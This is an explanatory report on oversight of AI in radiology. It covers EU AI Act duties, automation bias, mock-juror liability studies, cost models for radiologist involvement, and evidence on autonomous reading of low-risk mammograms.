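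Tools that draft reports also leave the final decision to the radiologist. Aidoc, for example, designed First Read to keep the radiologist's "oversight and final approval", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised the new drafting tools by June 2026, but that radiologists were already using them on patients in studies approved by ethics boards.

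The mammography rules also contain the closest thing to a test of quality. Each clinic must follow up its positive mammograms, compare biopsy results with each physician's findings and review the figures every year. This audit might eventually reveal a physician who signed a poor tool's answers without checking them. But it measures only the final answer, so a clinic can pass without recording any disagreement with the AI.

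### What the EU AI Act will ask of hospitals

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which will include most AI used for diagnosis in medical imaging. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Manufacturers will then have to design their products so that people can oversee them effectively, under the European Commission's *Article 14*. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers organisations that use the products, such as hospitals. Together they cover part of each test of a collaborative tool:

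| Test | What the Act will require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist examines the scan | The hospital gives oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | Whether somebody has to examine every scan |
| The radiologist can overrule the AI | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether they see the output before or after their own reading |
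| The hospital records disagreements | The hospital keeps the tool's automatic logs for at least six months | Whether the logs include the radiologist's answer |
| The hospital measures performance | The hospital monitors the tool, following the manufacturer's instructions | What to measure, if the instructions don't specify it |

A hospital that has reason to think a tool poses a risk must also suspend it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. This duty could be powerful, but a hospital that doesn't measure the tool's accuracy will seldom have reason to suspect a risk. Six months of logs may also be too little to detect even a sizeable fall in sensitivity.

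The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it, but has no such rule for medical scans. Separate EU law on radiation safety makes a health professional responsible for evaluating each X-ray or CT scan, but lets member states decide who qualifies.

### Presence or quality

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They point out that the manufacturer must make this awareness possible, although the bias is also caused by workload, training and the organisation of the work, which the hospital controls. A breach would also be hard to prove, because often nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

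Training failed in the large chest X-ray experiment, which suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. The Act also doesn't mention automation neglect, one of the radiologists' main errors in that experiment.

Ordinary compliance checks can't easily show whether human oversight works, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Technical standards might fill the gap, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that these standards refer to the latest research on how people use AI. But the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines and only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A useful standard would require hospitals to report results, such as the share of planted errors that their radiologists correct, rather than training certificates,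 which mostly prove attendance.

### When a radiologist overrules a correct AI

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues generally has to show that a doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that lay juries in the US usually decide whether there was a breach, after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint themselves. A correct AI mark on a scan doesn't prove a breach in either country, because a competent radiologist might reasonably have dismissed it.

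The radiologist is still the most likely person to be held liable. Traditional doctrine puts liability on clinicians, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, though AI makes responsibility harder to divide. A hospital may also be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own failures, such as keeping a tool in use after its records showed a fault. A new EU directive makes it easier to sue over defective software sold after 9 December 2026, but software that correctly flagged a bleed was not defective. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry the responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

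#### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave invented cases to more than 1,300 members of the public, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

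| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's position with jurors was much worse when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed. It wasn't significantly better when the AI had also missed the brain bleed. Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case, but in the cancer case the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

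Bernstein thinks people treat AI as magic until they hear that it makes mistakes. That fits the last row of the table, since dismissing a flag looks reasonable if half of all flags are false. It fits the 1% version less well, because there the AI sounds almost perfect. Jurors may have thought that a bleed that such a good tool missed must have been hard to see.

These error rates depend on how common the disease is among a hospital's patients, so a manufacturer's figure could be too high or too low for a given hospital and mislead a jury. A hospital that monitors its tool would have its own figure.

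The same group then varied when the radiologist read the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the output.

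Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading than after two. The published counts give 41%, which is still a large effect. After two readings, jurors sided with the patient about as often as they did in the earlier study when there was no AI (56.3%), so reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. But the radiologist who read first also looked at the scan twice, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

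Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading a scan twice takes longer but reduces liability for a missed finding. The delayed alert in Germany's PRAIM screening study could save some of that time, because it prompts a second look only when the AI's assessment differs strongly from the radiologist's.

#### Beyond American jurors

An earlier experiment was about treatment instead of diagnosis. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four cases in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice to provide standard or non-standard care, and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, using a case about a chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

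When the AI had recommended standard care, US adults rated doctors who followed it 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. The corresponding averages were 6.03 and 5.31 among German doctors, and 5.24 and 4.73 among German adults. When the AI had recommended non-standard care, ratings for doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it did not differ meaningfully in any group.

The German doctors' ratings matter most here because German courts appoint doctors as experts. They suggest that a different legal system wouldn't protect a doctor who overrules AI. But this case is weak evidence about missed findings, because dismissing a mark on a scan doesn't depart from accepted practice the way rejecting standard treatment does.

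In another experiment, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault between a victim, the user of a generative AI system, the organisation that deployed it and the AI itself. A third put some blame on the AI. After being told that the AI was not a legal person and couldn't bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim and the user. In a hospital, the user would be the radiologist. Patients can hardly be at fault for a missed bleed, so the radiologist might receive blame that belongs partly to the hospital that chose the tool. This is a guess, because the cases weren't about radiology.

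The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the participants all read short written cases, while real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial.

### Deference, extra tests and records

Radiologists face legal pressure to agree with AI mainly when it flags a problem. Mock jurors punished radiologists for rejecting a correct flag but didn't significantly reward them for agreeing with a mistaken all-clear. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has reason to accept even doubtful flags and order another test. Baird told Penn State that this leads to anxiety and follow-up care for patients. Two readers in the brain aneurysm experiment said they would feel the same pressure.

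The results give hospitals a reason to keep more detailed records. A log that contains only "AI positive, radiologist negative" would give a patient's lawyer the version of the case that jurors judged most harshly. A log that also includes the radiologist's first reading, the second look, the reason for the override and the tool's local error rate would probably help the defence. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently in the PACS, so the damaging evidence may exist even if a hospital doesn't record the details that would help its case.

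None of these experiments measured what doctors do. The pressure towards extra tests is a reasonable inference from jurors' answers and radiologists' comments. A hospital could check it by counting follow-up tests before and after introducing a tool.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Autonomous reading removes the problem of overruling AI, because no radiologist sees the scan. The best case for it is a mammogram that the AI rates as very low risk. The hospital chief executive David Lubarsky put the error rate of such all-clears at about three in 10,000 for women who aren't at high risk, and three European studies show whether that is plausible:

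- In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among the roughly 154,000 mammograms that the software had tagged "normal". That is 1.3 per 10,000.
- Among the first 80,000 women in Sweden's MASAI trial, mammograms that scored 1 to 7 out of 10 contained about two cancers per 10,000.
- A Norwegian study of 30,724 screening examinations, described by Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, estimated that using AI to choose which scans radiologists read could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If 70% of scans went unread and 5.5 women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening would find, that would be about two missed cancers per 10,000 unread scans.

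Lubarsky's figure is therefore believable as a count of the extra cancers a radiologist would have found, but it probably understates how many women with cancer get an all-clear. In MASAI's AI group, 15.5 women per 10,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, and the software gives its top score to fewer than half of such cancers. That leaves perhaps nine women per 10,000 who had a lower score and a later diagnosis. Radiologists missed those cancers too, and some weren't visible, so reading the scans wouldn't have helped all of these women.

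The hours saved are also worth less than they seem. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged "normal". At that speed, one radiologist would need about 34 hours to find each of the 20 cancers, which would cost about $8,200 at $240 an hour. A second radiologist also read each mammogram, which could double the cost. At 50 readings an hour, standard double reading takes about 46 hours for each extra cancer it finds. Reading low-risk scans quickly is therefore about as productive as work that European programmes already pay for. This comparison is rough, because the median doesn't show how long the slow readings took and the tag may have made radiologists less careful.

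All these figures can change with the equipment. In the Swiss comparison of mammography machines, more than a third of the cancers that radiologists found on the Philips machines would have been missed at that screening if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI left unflagged.

### Chest X-rays and general AI models

At least one autonomous product for chest X-rays has been on sale in Europe. In 2022, Oxipit received a CE mark for software that reports X-rays it finds healthy and sends the rest to a radiologist, according to The Verge Today. A rival, behold.ai, said it had clearance to diagnose normal chest X-rays in 2020, but UK regulators required a radiologist to evaluate every decision. Clearance to sell such a product therefore doesn't always allow hospitals to use it without a radiologist. The FDA isn't opposed to autonomy in principle, since it authorised software in 2018 that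 detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist, but that software looks for a single disease.

A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions. In Greater Manchester's tests, Annalise's software at its widest setting left 62% of X-rays unflagged and missed an estimated 2.7% of lung cancers. If 1% of patients had lung cancer, that would be about four missed cancers per 10,000 unflagged X-rays, not far from the mammography figures. But the test excluded cancers missed in the original report and counted only lung cancer. The software could report 83 other findings that didn't trigger a flag, so an unflagged X-ray could still be abnormal.

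An autonomous reader would need to cover everything on the image, as models that write full reports are meant to do. The quality of these models varies widely. In the comparison at Seoul National University Hospital, the best model had fewer serious misses than the hospital's own reports, and the worst had about three times as many. The five models did not include the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how well those would perform. Seth argues that models of this kind still lack judgement about what a finding means for a particular patient. That is a fair objection for complicated CT scans, but a weaker one for screening mammograms, where the only decision is whether to recall the patient.

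### Putting a price on a radiologist's reading

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, built a model that chooses, scan by scan, whether to involve a person. It can take the AI's answer alone, ask a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's answer, or ask a radiologist who has. In simplified form, it involves a radiologist when:

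expected score with the radiologist − expected score of the AI alone > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of the radiologist's time, measured in points of the score. The score is 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the truth. A reader who gives an abnormality an 80% chance scores 0.8 if it is present and 0.2 if it isn't.

The data come from 159 of the radiologists in the large chest X-ray experiment. Gao and colleagues trained the model on 259 X-rays and tested it on 65, for two kinds of abnormality: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

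| Average score when human time is free | Lungs | Heart and middle of chest |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| Radiologist with AI on every X-ray | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| Model chooses for each X-ray | 0.795 | 0.768 |

The reported overall gain of 0.025 comes from choosing how each X-ray is read, rather than having a radiologist with AI read them all. Radiologists with AI also happen to beat the AI alone by about 0.025 (0.757 against 0.7325), averaged over both kinds of abnormality. On these figures, a hospital that must choose one policy for every X-ray should involve a radiologist only if *c* is below about 0.025.

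Converting *c* into money weakens the apparent case for automation. At $240 an hour, a radiologist who takes 138 seconds over an X-ray costs $9.20. Dividing that by 0.025 gives $368, so the radiologist is worth the cost if turning a completely wrong answer into a completely right one is worth more than $368. Correcting a missed pneumonia or heart problem is surely worth more than that.

The same conversion puts the model's other results in perspective:

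| Cost *c* | Value of correcting a complete error that this implies | Lung decisions with a radiologist | Heart and chest decisions with a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 93.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.02 | $460 | 53.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | $184 | 7.7% | 0% |
| 0.10 | $92 | 0% | 0% |

The model stops using radiologists only at prices that put a very low value on a correct diagnosis. In a department with a long backlog, however, each reading delays another patient, and that delay could cost far more than $9.20.

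For the heart and the middle of the chest, radiologists with AI did worse than the AI alone, which the average also hides. Involving them on every X-ray therefore lowered the score even when their time was treated as free. A few unusual X-rays among the 65 tested could have caused this, but it fits the original experiment, in which radiologists were bad at combining the AI's answer with their own.

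The score leaves out much of what matters to a patient. It treats a missed abnormality and a false alarm as equally bad, and covers only two kinds of abnormality. The model also counts the radiologist's time separately for each kind, although one look at the X-ray covers both and might reveal a broken rib as well. Reporting uncertainty accurately can lower a reader's score. If there is a 30% chance that an abnormality is present, a reader who says "30%" will score 0.58 on average, while one who says "0%" will score 0.70. The model also ignores the value of the record that a radiologist's answer creates, which the hospital needs to detect when its AI becomes less accurate.

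### Safeguards for unread scans

If a hospital left some scans unread, a random audit would be a weak safeguard when misses are rare. If a programme left 70,000 mammograms unread a year and radiologists checked a random 5% of them, or 3,500, they would find fewer than one missed cancer on average, assuming two per 10,000. Detecting a doubling of that miss rate would take about 40,000 readings, using the same statistical test as for a fall in sensitivity. Matching unread scans to a cancer registry would cover every woman, but the results would arrive a year or two late.

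Faster checks have to look for causes of failure. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each model of scanner, test the AI on a stored set of known cancers before every software change, and track the share of scans the AI clears each week. If that share jumped, radiologists would resume reading every scan until someone found out why. The hospital would need enough radiologists to do this, which is a good reason not to cut posts as soon as the AI goes live.

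The threshold should also start low, so that at first only the lowest-risk scans go unread. A radiologist should still read the scans of women at high risk and of anyone with symptoms.

Patients should also be told when no radiologist has read their scan. The AI Act requires telling people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but only for listed uses such as employment and credit, not for AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. A hospital could still say so in the result letter and offer a radiologist's reading on request. Seth reports that patients largely prefer AI as a second reader, so many might accept the offer, which would reduce the savings.

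If no radiologist reads a scan, Seth warns, the hospital, the doctor who ordered it and the manufacturer could all dispute who is to blame for an error. The hospital should settle liability in its contract before letting the AI report scans alone. A manufacturer's refusal to accept any liability for those results suggests that it lacks confidence in its product.

### Whether every scan needs a radiologist

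Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham compares radiology to flying in *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). He told Hall that planes have largely flown themselves for decades, but he would still choose one with two pilots. The comparison slightly overstates how well radiologists can catch AI errors. Pilots usually notice when an autopilot fails, but a radiologist who spends 16 seconds on a scan marked "normal" may never learn that it showed a cancer.

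A better argument for keeping radiologists is that they can notice things the AI was never designed to find, and their readings are the quickest evidence that a tool has started to fail. Low-risk mammograms are fast to read, so having a radiologist check them takes little time.

Where there are too few radiologists, however, requiring one to read every scan can leave some women unscreened or waiting months for a result. The likely harm from unread mammograms is also within a range that researchers have accepted. MASAI's designers were willing to tolerate a 20% rise in interval cancers, or about 3.5 per 10,000 women. The European figures suggest that leaving the lowest-risk mammograms unread would miss one or two cancers per 10,000 women screened, and a later screening would catch some of those.

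A programme with a severe shortage of radiologists therefore has a reasonable case for a randomised trial of leaving low-risk mammograms unread, with interval cancers as the main outcome. A well-resourced hospital has a much weaker case, because its radiologists can spare the 16 seconds. For emergency CT and other scans that can show many diseases, the evidence does not yet justify leaving out the radiologist wherever one is available.
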